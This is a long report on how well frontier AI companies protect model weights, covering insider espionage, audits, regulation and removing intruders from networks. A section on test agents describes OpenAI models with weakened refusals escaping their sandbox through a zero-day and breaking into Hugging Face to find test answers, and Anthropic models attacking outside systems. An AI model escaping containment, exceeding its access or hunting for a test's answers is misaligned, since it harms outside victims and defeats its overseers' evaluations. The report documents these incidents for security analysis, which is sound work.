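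According to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, the engineer's lawyer said the allegations were out of character and pointed out that prosecutors had not charged his client with stealing trade secrets or working for a foreign state. NDTV, citing a court filing, reports that the engineer was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. Investigators have not established that anyone directed him, that anyone received a recording, or that the recorder captured anything useful. OpenAI has found no indication that he improperly took weights, source code or customer data.

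Executives used the room to discuss unpublished research and future products. If the allegations are true, no limit on outgoing data would have stopped the engineer's method.

NDTV reported that the discovery didn't surprise former employees. Five people familiar with the matter said that some staff had been raising security concerns with OpenAI's leaders since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and that some came to think management cared more about keeping up with competitors. OpenAI responded that it invests heavily in defences against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions show the programme is working. One of the five said that in August 2026 an OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure. Such a large effort suggests that the company thought a lot needed fixing.

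In the filing for its share listing, Anthropic told investors that people seeking jobs under false identities had targeted the company and would probably continue to do so, Constantin reports. The statement is credible because Anthropic would face legal trouble for misleading investors, but it leaves open whether the company ever hired one of these applicants. Anthropic also warned in the filing that outsiders could pressure employees into sharing sensitive data, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies routinely list everything that might go wrong in such documents, so this warning is not a sign that employees have already been pressured.

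The Financial Times discussed three espionage cases in November 2026, and only the OpenAI recorder case involved a frontier AI company. In the second, prosecutors charged a Russian with stalking staff of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software. The third concerned a relationship between the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia and a woman whom American officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. Albeu's *Sa u kushton spiunazhi gjigantëve të teknologjisë?* reports that Nvidia's board reinstated the chief executive 11 days after he resigned. The board said it had received high-level government guidance that his return posed no risk to national security. No theft of AI secrets is known in the Nvidia case.

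Randy Watt told Mint that for every person caught, there are "half a dozen" more. He gave no basis for the number, and his firm sells threat assessments, so it benefits from alarm. Companies also accuse one another of gaining secrets by hiring each other's staff, as in the litigation between OpenAI and Apple. Hiring may well be a more common route than hidden recorders, though claims in a lawsuit are unproven until a court decides them.

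### The escapes of test agents

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test of their hacking ability and attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face. The incident shows how well OpenAI could isolate a system and how quickly it noticed when the isolation failed, but it does not belong with the intrusions because no outsider was trying to steal anything from the company.

OpenAI was testing models whose refusals it had weakened, according to its account in ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*. The models were supposed to reach the network only to install software, through a program that stored copies of common packages. They found a zero-day in this program, gained greater privileges, moved to other machines and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that they accessed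 a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with the public models it hosts.

Two OpenAI researchers said in a talk that the models had first exploited the package program weeks earlier, on 26 May (Axios, *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*, 2026). Fortune (2026) dates their entry into Hugging Face to 9 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes what happened next. OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On 19 July, 54 days after the first exploit, OpenAI identified the attack on its own package program. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel credentials that its models had used, learned that Hugging Face had already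 done so, and realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. It publicly took responsibility the next day.

OpenAI credits its own security team with discovering the activity. This is compatible with Willison's timeline, because OpenAI did find the attack on its own network, but only after the victim had gone public.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, concluded that the agents had made no attempt at stealth and had issued malformed and pointless commands, Gallagher and colleagues report. OpenAI still took 54 days to identify them, so a careful spy might stay hidden for much longer. However, strange commands are normal in a test of hacking ability, so the security team had more reason to ignore them there than it would have on the servers that hold the weights.

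OpenAI's models defeated a barrier, but Anthropic attributes its own incidents to a misconfigured environment, supplied by a third party, that had no barrier. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, so they treated real systems as part of the exercise. Financial Express reports that one of them published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real machines before it was removed. NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning* reports that Anthropic later told investors that four of its models had broken into outside systems. In one case a model gained administrator access, changed settings and read someone's private information.

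Anthropic's failure was easier to prevent, because someone could have checked the connection before the tests began. Ciaran Martin called the failures sloppy and said a mainstream security firm could face lawsuits and possibly regulators for similar mistakes. Jake Williams, a former NSA hacker, called them negligence, because neither company initially noticed that its models were attacking outsiders. OpenAI has a somewhat better excuse, because its models used a zero-day. But OpenAI's test relied on software for isolation, and RAND's SL4 does not rely on software for the most important limits.

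### Whether the finding of no confirmed theft still holds

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. It noted other breaches at leading AI companies, including an intrusion into Microsoft's email systems.

In 2023, the weights of Meta's first Llama model spread across the internet after Meta had given them to approved researchers. Someone violated the conditions of access but didn't need to break into Meta's systems, so whether the leak counts as theft depends on the definition.

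As of early December 2026, the finding still appears to hold for frontier AI companies. Neither the Hacktron researchers nor the users who reached Mythos Preview are known to have obtained any weights, and OpenAI has found no sign that the engineer accused of planting the recorder obtained any. For AI companies in general, the finding now needs qualifying, because Fireworks has acknowledged that intruders accessed some customers' unfinished or incomplete weights. Whether this counts as a confirmed theft depends on whether the intruders copied the weights.

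### What the silence is worth

The absence of a confirmed theft is some evidence that no theft has happened, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely a theft would be to become public. Suppose, for illustration, that before looking at the record someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a thief has taken a frontier company's weights. Suppose also that a theft would have a 30% chance of public confirmation, and that nobody confirms a theft that did not happen.

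In 1,000 imagined worlds that fit these assumptions, a theft happens in 200, and the public learns of it in 60 of those. That leaves 140 worlds with a secret theft and 800 with no theft, all of which look the same from outside. A year without a publicly confirmed theft should therefore lower the estimated chance that one happened only from 20% to about 15% (140 out of 940).

The 30% is the chance that the company detects the theft (60%) multiplied by the chance that a detected theft becomes public (50%). The table starts from these values and then raises each of them.

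| Chance that the company detects a theft | Chance that a detected theft becomes public | Chance of public confirmation | Estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| 90% | 50% | 45% | 12% |
| 60% | 90% | 54% | 10% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 5% |

Better detection helps the public only modestly if companies keep half of what they find secret. It helps the company much more, because the company knows what its own monitoring has found. If a company has a 60% chance of detecting a breach and has found nothing, it can lower its estimate of the chance that it has been breached from 20% to about 9%. With a 90% chance of detection, it can lower the estimate to about 2%. Executives with good monitoring can therefore be sincerely confident even when outsiders still have reason to doubt.

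The starting estimate matters more than the silence. The silence should lower an estimate of 50% to about 41%, and an estimate of 5% to just under 4%.

The record gives some reason to think that 30% is not far too low. OpenAI kept the 2023 break-in from the public for more than a year, and it came out only because insiders talked. Gregory Allen, a former American defence official, told Gallagher and colleagues that Anthropic had found its models' attacks "because they started looking for them". Many of the experts RAND interviewed also knew of state operations that had never become public. The recorder case points the other way, since it was public within two weeks, but it involved an arrest, which is harder to keep secret than the copying of a file.

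If a breach can take 15 months to become public, the absence of public reports as of December 2026 is fair evidence about thefts in 2024 but hardly any about thefts in November 2026. The evidence is therefore weakest for the newest models, which a thief would most want.

### The lag of rival developers

The performance of rival developers' models may be better evidence of whether weights have been stolen than the absence of reported thefts. A rival with a leading American model's weights could run the model, distill it without limit and probably catch up quickly. Yet open models, many of them from Chinese developers, still trail the best closed ones by several months. This gap suggests, but does not prove, that no rival has stolen the weights.

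Rivals' efforts to catch up support this argument. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A developer that had a model's weights would not need to buy answers from it. The accusation comes from one side, but if it is right, the companies probably did not have those models' weights.

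The argument covers only thieves who would use a stolen model to build better ones and then show the results. An intelligence service might use a stolen model for hacking and never give it to a developer. A developer might have too few chips to gain much from it, or might hold back its best models to avoid suspicion. A thief who took one model two years ago would be behind again by now and have as much reason as anyone else to distill newer ones.

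Suppose that, in the same 1,000 worlds, rivals would still lag as they do now in 90% of those without a theft, but in only 50% of those where a rival developer had secretly stolen the weights. If all the thieves are rival developers, the lag lowers the estimated chance of a theft from 15% to about 9%. If half are intelligence services that keep the model to themselves, their thefts don't affect the lag, and the estimate falls only to about 12%.

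## What an independent security audit would establish, and what has been published

Public evidence can't establish whether a foreign state could steal a frontier AI company's model weights, because most of the relevant information is internal to the company. In an independent security audit, outsiders with access to non-public evidence examine the company's security against stated criteria and do not answer to the company for their findings.

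Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a broader audit that would check a company's claims about both safety and security, and compare its practices with relevant standards. Theft falls under one of their four categories of risk, and the others are misuse, unintended model behaviour, and social harms such as addiction to AI. An auditor could therefore spend months studying how a company's models behave without examining whether a spy could copy them.

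### The parts of an audit

Suppose a company claims that a criminal syndicate probably couldn't steal the weights of its best unreleased model. To check this, an auditor needs a standard for how much security is enough. One candidate is RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), which adapts 262 controls from the NIST catalogue to protect weights against organised criminals and insiders. SL3 isn't meant to stop states, so it would not be enough for checking a claim about them.

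An audit's scope is the systems and period it covers. An audit limited to the public chatbot's servers would miss the research cluster that holds the unreleased model. Access is what the auditors may see and do, such as reading network equipment settings or questioning engineers without a manager present. Independence depends on who chose the auditors, who pays them, and who can dismiss them or edit their report.

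Auditors might base their findings on the company's policies, its settings, or a test such as trying to send a large file out of the network. Financial auditors often check a sample of transactions, because a few small errors hardly change the total. Sampling works badly for security, because an intruder looks for the one weak point. If a company has 200 network exits and one lacks a limit on outgoing data, an auditor who checks 20 at random has a 10% chance of finding it.

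The opinion is the auditors' conclusion, including how confident they are and what they left out. An audit that only the board sees can still improve a company's security, but it doesn't help outsiders judge that security.

### Six things that people may take for an audit

In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm assesses a service provider's controls against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over several months. The accountants see non-public evidence and give an opinion. But the company describes its own system and chooses its own controls, and the criteria don't specify what kind of attacker the controls should stop. A clean report on a chatbot service might show that the company promptly closes the accounts of staff who leave. It would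 show very little about whether a foreign intelligence service could steal the model weights, and it might not cover the research systems at all. Companies usually give the full report only to customers who agree to keep it confidential.

An ISO 27001 certificate shows that an organisation has a working process for identifying its security risks, deciding what to do about each, and reviewing the results. The organisation can accept a risk instead of reducing it, so a company that knowingly accepted the risk of theft by a state could still hold the certificate.

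A penetration test, in which a company pays specialists to try to break in, can prove that the company is below SL4 but can't prove that it has reached SL4. Testers who reach the weights have proved that a route existed, but a failed attempt shows only that this team could not reach them in the time and under the rules that the company set. A few testers working for several weeks are far weaker than the 100 specialists working for a year in RAND's OC4 class, and they normally may not bribe or threaten staff.

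A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) describes the Hacktron researchers' break-in at OpenAI as part of such a programme, although the forum where they started was outside its scope. Their success was good evidence of a weakness, but a year without reports would do little to show that a company was secure, because outsiders may have looked elsewhere or sold what they found. Participants in a bug bounty also don't have to examine the whole company or give an opinion on its security.

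A confidential government assessment could be the most informative of the six, since intelligence agencies know of state techniques that private testers have never seen, but the public may learn only that it took place. Most publicly known government tests concern the models' behaviour. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes one in which experts at Britain's AI Security Institute needed six hours to find a general way around GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version. An assessment of weight security would have the same limitation if the company later changed its network and did not invite the assessors back.

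The last case is a confidential review that a newspaper makes public, like those reported on 4 December 2026. The company doesn't approve the newspaper's wording, but whoever leaked the review may have chosen details to embarrass or defend the company. Without the reviewers' names, methods and dates, readers can't tell whether the review was an independent audit.

### What the companies have published

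OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advertise SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates for services they sell to businesses. These help a bank decide whether to send customer records to the companies, but they were not designed to test whether a state could steal an unreleased model.

Anthropic has published the most about its own risks. Its redacted August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on weight security and another on what the company removes before publication. The weight security section is in an appendix on how Anthropic monitors and blocks its own models when staff use them internally. The same controls may stop a human thief, but an argument that they would contain a model doesn't show that they would stop a spy who had recruited an administrator.

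Anthropic gave more details in November. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), the company now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters and has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. How much that number shows about its security depends on how many vulnerabilities remain and whether any of them gave access to weights. An auditor could find out both without publishing a list of flaws.

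Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to protect the weights better. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei ruled out a security incident as the cause. A delay is expensive, so it is better evidence than another promise that the company takes security seriously. It also implies that Anthropic did not think its protection in November was good enough for the next model.

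OpenAI's framework calls for regular third-party audits, so auditors' findings may exist, but OpenAI is not known to have published an auditor's opinion on the security of its model weights. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published only their own accounts of their security.

Guidelight AI Standards, a non-profit founded by two former OpenAI employees, compared the five companies using dozens of reports on their safety practices. Seetharaman reports in *Une étude révèle que les entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA ne sont pas* that Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google a D+, xAI a D− and Meta an F. The study graded six practices, including how far each company allows outside review. Google lost marks because it had not yet carried out its latest safety plans. The study mainly assessed whether companies can contain their own models, so the grades do not rank the companies' defences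 against spies.

None of the five companies is known to have published a dated opinion from named outside auditors on which class of attacker it could stop from stealing its model weights. Such an opinion would have to cover research clusters as well as the public-facing service, and insiders as well as outside intruders. It would also have to distinguish what the auditors tested themselves from what the company told them.

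### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to describe how much confidence an audit justifies. They are separate from RAND's Security Levels (SLs), which rate the defences themselves. An AAL-4 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a company is only at SL2.

The levels range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification. To illustrate the levels, the last column below applies them to one security claim, a limit on how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights. That column is not part of the proposal.

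| Level | How the audit works | Checking a limit on outgoing data |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and rely heavily on information from the company | They read the company's description of the limit and test it on exits the company shows them |
| AAL-2 | They see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole | They obtain network records, choose the exits themselves and ask who can change the limit |
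| AAL-3 | They take still less for granted | They measure all outgoing traffic continuously with their own equipment |
| AAL-4 | They can rule out significant deception by the company | They also establish that there are no hidden exits or copies, and that nobody has falsified the measurements |

Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for all frontier developers. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon, and consider the top two levels not yet feasible. AAL-4 would be especially hard to reach for weight security, because the auditors would have to show that no extra copy of the weights exists anywhere in a company with many thousands of machines.

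The higher levels protect against honest mistakes as well as lies. Anthropic believed its hacking tests had no internet connection, and would presumably have told an auditor so. An AAL-1 auditor might have accepted this, but an auditor who measured the traffic would have found the open connection.

An opinion can also go out of date within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when one of them is no longer met. For example, an opinion covering two data centres might lapse when the company starts storing weights in a third. They suggest periodic reviews for things that change slowly, such as management, and automated monitoring for things that change fast, such as network settings.

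Several of the paper's co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which have since signed agreements to assess OpenAI. Assessors stand to gain from more demand for assessments, though they also know better than most what companies withhold. The paper states that its co-authors' employers do not necessarily endorse it.

### Why unverified security is a problem even if it is good

A company with excellent security that nobody can confirm is safer than one with poor security, but outsiders have to treat the two alike. This makes it harder for rivals to slow down together. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that developers must improve their models more slowly, so that work on preventing risks can keep up. The argument that this requires verified security has three premises:

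1. A company will slow down only if it expects that its rivals won't use the time to overtake it.
2. It could be overtaken by a competitor that secretly carries on, or by a foreign developer that steals a model from any of the leading companies.
3. Outsiders can't see whether a competitor is really holding back, or whether it could stop a thief.

Suppose two American companies agree to pause for six months. If a foreign developer steals the second company's best model, the first company also loses its lead over that developer, however good its own defences are. Its willingness to pause therefore depends partly on the second company's security, which it can't inspect. Secrecy also makes it harder to check whether each company is keeping to the pause, because an isolated cluster looks much the same from outside whether it is training a forbidden model or running permitted experiments. A shared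 auditor could report on each company's security and compliance without revealing its secrets to the other.

This might not be enough. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that fear of a hidden Chinese advantage influences American policy more than benchmarks do. Policymakers might discount an audit opinion just as easily. This objection is more serious between states than between companies. OpenAI and Anthropic could accept the same auditors, and courts could enforce their contracts. But the US and China would each suspect the other's inspectors of spying, and probably neither would let them near its most valuable models.

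Governments also need to know how secure the companies are, because a state that stole a model with strong hacking ability could use it against hospitals and power companies, and officials have to decide how urgently to prepare. If they can't tell whether a company is at SL2 or SL4, they can either assume a theft and spend money on defences that may prove unnecessary, or assume the weights are safe and risk being unprepared. Even if the company is secure, officials need evidence of that before they can safely forgo the extra defences.

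Finally, a company can relax unverified security without anyone outside noticing. Because Anthropic had published its ASL-3 standard, its decision to exclude sophisticated insiders from the standard drew criticism. Outsiders would find it much harder to notice an engineer raising the limit on outgoing data for a training run and forgetting to lower it again. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers who have written with leading staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, as saying that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed". They were referring to safeguards on models that companies use internally, but customers and regulators can't see defences against theft either.

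It is sometimes sensible for a company to relax a security control. A control may block much research while stopping hardly any attacks, and a company that could never remove controls would be reluctant to try new ones. An auditor who returns regularly can tell whether the company relaxed a control after careful thought or let it lapse.

### Objections to audits

Companies have a good reason to keep security findings confidential. An intruder could learn where to attack from a report that a certain building has no limit on outgoing data. Even a rating published without details could help a state choose the easiest target. That risk is smaller, because a capable intelligence service can probably find the weakest company without one, and a company that was alone in refusing to publish its rating would attract suspicion anyway.

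Another objection is that audits encourage companies to satisfy the auditor instead of stopping attackers. Auditors may find it easier to check whether a company has each of 262 controls than whether it would stop a criminal syndicate, so a company with badly configured controls could still pass. Brundage and colleagues themselves warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise".

Passing an audit is stronger evidence of security when auditors rarely pass companies that fall short. Suppose that half of the companies claiming SL3 have reached it, and that auditors pass 95% of those. A pass then raises the chance that a company's claim is true from 50% to about 66% if auditors also pass half of the other companies, but to 95% if they pass only 5% of them. Outsiders therefore need to know how strict the auditors are, which is hard to tell when nearly all the results are secret.

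Auditors would also be attractive targets. A firm that audited five frontier companies would hold notes on the unrepaired flaws of all five, and might have weaker defences than any of them. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes incidents at all three companies in which one outside firm was reportedly involved. The incidents show that a problem at one specialist supplier can affect several AI companies, although they did not involve the theft of weights. An evaluator with an employee's access also adds to the risk from insiders.

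Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Auditors could also keep their notes on computers that never leave the building. These precautions make it harder to steal information from the auditors, but they also give the company more control over the auditors' working conditions.

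The shortage of qualified auditors may be the hardest problem. Anyone judging whether a company meets SL4 or SL5 has to know how the best intelligence services operate, and most people with that knowledge work for a government or used to. Even the experts RAND consulted disagreed about what these levels require. An auditor without that knowledge could check that the prescribed measures were in place but would have to rely on someone else's judgment that they were the right ones.

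A small field also makes independence harder. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, argues that the organisations likely to check AI companies have close financial and personal connections with Anthropic. A competitor that failed an audit by Anthropic's associates could reasonably complain, though such connections do not prove that an evaluator would hide a bad result. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that people wait before moving between a company and its auditor. They also want standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. Waiting periods would reduce bias but also exclude some of the few people who can do the work.

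### Publishing the opinion and withholding the findings

Most of the reasons for confidentiality apply to detailed findings, so a company could publish the auditors' opinion and keep the rest secret. Brundage and colleagues propose publishing summaries or redacted reports and giving the full version to the board, senior executives and, in some cases, regulators.

The published part has to be more specific than a rating to be useful. A hypothetical opinion might read: "Over four months, eight of us tried to take the weights of the company's two most capable models. We chose which systems to test and questioned staff in private. We think the company would stop a criminal syndicate on the network, but we do not think it would stop an engineer who maintains the training cluster." The opinion would also give the dates, identify who paid, and list any changes the company had requested.

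That opinion reveals a weakness against insiders, which some companies would want to hide. They could be given a fixed time to repair it before publication, as software companies commonly are when researchers find flaws in their products. Some weaknesses can't be repaired in a few months, though, and a company allowed to delay publication until it had fixed everything might never publish.

In a comparable arrangement, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stages mock attacks on every American nuclear power plant at least once every three years. It publishes a yearly summary of the results but keeps the details of each plant's weaknesses secret. This lets the public see that the defences are tested without showing saboteurs where they are weak. An equivalent for AI would be harder to run, because a data centre's defences change much faster than a nuclear plant's, and there are so few frontier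 companies that readers of a summary could work out which one did badly.

### What makes verification work in other industries

The RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from seven American systems for enforcing security standards, including those for nuclear sites, chemical plants and health care. It identifies four elements that such systems need: a capable body in charge, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and a way to enforce it. When one or more of these was weak, companies complied less and left more gaps in their security. Because the study relies on comparisons and interviews, it can't show how much each element contributes.

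The body in charge needs lasting legal authority as well as expertise. Congress let the authority for the federal programme on chemical plant security expire in July 2023, so inspections stopped and nobody could enforce the requirements, though they still made sense. AI oversight has a similar weakness in staffing. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that the head of CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, resigned in July 2026 after only three months.

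Federal rules require hospitals and insurers to protect electronic patient records, but the health department's inspector general found in 2024 that the department's audits had checked only eight of 180 requirements, none of which concerned physical or technical safeguards. A hospital could have been audited without anyone testing whether a hacker could get in. An audit of an AI company that examined its policies but not its network would have the same fault.

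Mitch and colleagues also recommend matching requirements to each company's risk and resources. Otherwise a small developer might face the same costs as one with a far more dangerous model. They recommend that companies help develop the requirements, which makes the rules more practical but also gives companies a chance to weaken them.

They then compare four ways to apply these lessons to AI:

- **Government-enforced standards.** Congress would require high-risk developers to submit security plans and accept inspections. Government specialists would try to break in, and regulators could suspend a company's operations.
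- **Authorisation for federal use.** Developers would need a third-party security audit before selling to the government, which could withdraw its approval.
- **Industry certification.** A group of companies would agree on standards, hire outside auditors and publish a register of members that passed.
- **Self-regulation with government help.** Companies would choose their own measures, and agencies would offer intelligence, testing and staff vetting.

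Mitch and colleagues expect the first option to give the most protection and to have the greatest potential for enforcing measures that could stop states. It would also be the most expensive for companies. The second would leave out developers that don't sell to the government, and the third might have lenient standards so that companies would join. These are judgements, since nobody has tried any of these arrangements on frontier AI companies. The concern about voluntary schemes is plausible, though, because a company far below SL4 has little reason to join a scheme that would make that public.

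### What laws and agreements require

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework that describes how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes or transfer. They must also say how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the law does not require an independent security audit. They can remove details that would endanger trade secrets or security, but must describe and justify what they remove.

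SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A company that discovered a foreign intelligence service had copied its best model would not have to report the theft under that definition, even though the harm might come later.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows a similar approach. Large developers will have to publish frameworks that cover the security of model weights, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state is setting up an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers. The office could develop expertise in checking companies' claims, but it will start with few people who can judge defences against attacks by a national government.

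The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect the models and their physical infrastructure. Its code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, although the Act still applies to Meta. Signatories must tell the AI Office which attackers they aim to stop, and must report serious security breaches, including the exfiltration of weights, within five days of learning of them. This is much stricter than California's rule on theft, but the reports go to officials, not the public.

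Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by requesting information, evaluating models and imposing fines. It can request information about weight security, because the Act covers it. The response is only the company's own account, so the request is not an audit unless independent specialists check the answers. The code's requirement for outside evaluators mainly concerns the risks that models pose, so a company could meet it without letting anyone test its network.

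The proposed FRONTIER Act, introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan in July 2026, would let the government suspend the development or deployment of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Transformer. Officials could use that power against a company with poor weight security only if they considered the likely theft of its model to be such a risk. They would also need reliable information about the company's defences before a theft happened.

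Six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. They promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). An external auditor could examine defences against theft, but the agreements OpenAI has linked to the accord deal with the behaviour and monitoring of its models. Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that one company abandoning its voluntary commitments could endanger the public, InfoCom reports.

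Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic promised to admit them in September 2026, and OpenAI said it would match the promise. Both now have evaluators or agreements with them, although OpenAI's arrangement gives them less access than its employees have. An evaluator with such access might notice that too many people can read the weights, but one whose expertise is in how models behave may have no experience of counter-espionage.

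On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed five principles for federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and the government could block training as well as release. According to Hot Air, the tests he wants include attempts to defeat a company's protection of weights and algorithmic secrets, which would cover theft directly. His other principles would add permanent evaluators inside the companies. According to thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei presents the principles as a minimum and opposes a broad federal law that would override state rules.

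*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes another system of inspection from inside, modelled on the oversight of large banks and nuclear plants. Government agencies would have six months to publish a scale of AI hazards, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with safeguards for each level. Independent examiners would check that companies applied the safeguards. Theft of model weights is not listed as a separate hazard, but it could lead to the first two, so the agencies would have good reason to include weight security among the safeguards.

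## Why attackers are hard to remove from a compromised system

A company may learn from an alarm, an audit or a call from another victim that intruders are already in its network. Removing them is often harder than keeping them out would have been, because the company has to use computers and accounts that the intruders may control.

Initial access is the way an intruder first gets in, for instance with a stolen password. Persistence is his ability to keep or regain access after restarts, password changes or partial clean-up. Damage is whatever he does while he has access, and it can be great even without persistence, as when a thief copies a model's weights in one night and never returns. A spy who sits in a network for a year and takes nothing has done little damage so far, but he is still there. Repairing the flaw that let him in stops others from using it, but he may no longer need it.

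Evicting an intruder means removing every route by which they could return, which is hard because a single missed route is enough to let them back in. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes a suspected Chinese group that typically worked through one main backdoor, a hidden way into a system, and kept at least two other compromised devices in reserve. If defenders have a 90% chance of finding each route, independently of the others, they will find all of them 73% of the time when there are three routes and 35% of the time when there are ten.

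Real defenders may do better than this, since one discovery often leads to the next. If the same malicious program is on five machines, defenders who find one copy can use its name and the address it contacts to help find the others. Careful intruders try to prevent this. The Hacker News (2026) quotes the security company Volexity on a group that gives its malware a different name and a different way of surviving on each device. This group apparently overlaps with the one Yoder and colleagues describe.

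### Where access can survive

| Where the intruder has access | Clean-up that leaves it in place | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts and tokens | A new password, which may not end open sessions or cancel keys issued to programs | Ending all sessions, cancelling all tokens and keys, and removing unknown login devices |
| Identity system | New passwords for every user | Replacing the system's own signing keys and rebuilding its servers |
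| Installed software | Restarting the machine, or deleting one malicious program | Erasing the disk and reinstalling from a trusted copy |
| Build and update pipelines | Reinstalling machines with the company's own software | Rebuilding the pipeline on clean machines, and then everything it produced |
| Network appliances | Reinstalling every laptop and server | Reloading software known to be good, or replacing the device |
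| Firmware | Reinstalling the operating system, or fitting a new disk | Rewriting the chip with outside equipment, or replacing the hardware |
| Suppliers | Rebuilding the company's entire network | Cutting the connection until the supplier has cleaned up, then issuing new credentials |
| Recruited staff | Any purely technical measure | Ending the person's access and checking everything they set up |

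After a login, a system issues a token, a digital pass that saves the user from entering a password for every request. Programs can have tokens too. Microsoft warns defenders about malicious OAuth applications, which are programs that have permission to act on an account without its password. In the intrusions that Yoder and colleagues investigated, the intruders used applications with permission to read any mailbox in the organisation. They could have kept reading an executive's mail even if she had changed her password.

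An organisation's identity system checks passwords and issues tokens. It signs each token with a secret key, so anyone who has the key can make valid tokens in other people's names. The *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, describes how a group linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key in 2023 to enter the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. Changing passwords at the State Department, one of the victims, would not have kept the group out, because it was using forged tokens.

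An intruder in a build pipeline can get victims to install malicious code themselves. In the SolarWinds case, Russia's foreign intelligence service added malicious code to updates for Orion, a network management program. The tampered updates went out between March and June 2020, and the security company FireEye discovered them only that December. A customer who erased an infected server that spring and installed the latest official version would have reinstalled the malicious code.

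Network appliances are special-purpose devices such as firewalls and storage boxes. Most can't run the detection software that companies install on laptops and servers, and Yoder and colleagues found that companies often leave them out of their inventories. In May 2023 the security company Barracuda discovered that attackers had been exploiting a zero-day in its email-filtering appliances since October 2022. It sent out a patch, but patching a device doesn't remove what an intruder has already left on it. In June Barracuda told owners of compromised appliances to replace the hardware, regardless of which patches they had installed.

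Firmware is software stored in a machine's components, and some of it runs before the operating system starts. Publicly known firmware intrusions are rare compared with those that use stolen accounts. Most companies can reasonably check firmware last, but a company that expects attacks by leading states can't ignore it.

The case that Volexity investigated shows how a compromised supplier can leave attackers a way back in after a clean-up. In September 2025, Volexity found that the group had been in an organisation's network for at least 18 months. The organisation cleaned its systems, but the group returned by logging in to the firewall with stolen administrator credentials. From there it gave itself remote access and put new malware on a storage device. Investigators later discovered that the group had compromised the outside firm that managed the organisation's computers, which was probably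 how it had first got in. Cleaning all of the organisation's own machines would not have closed that route.

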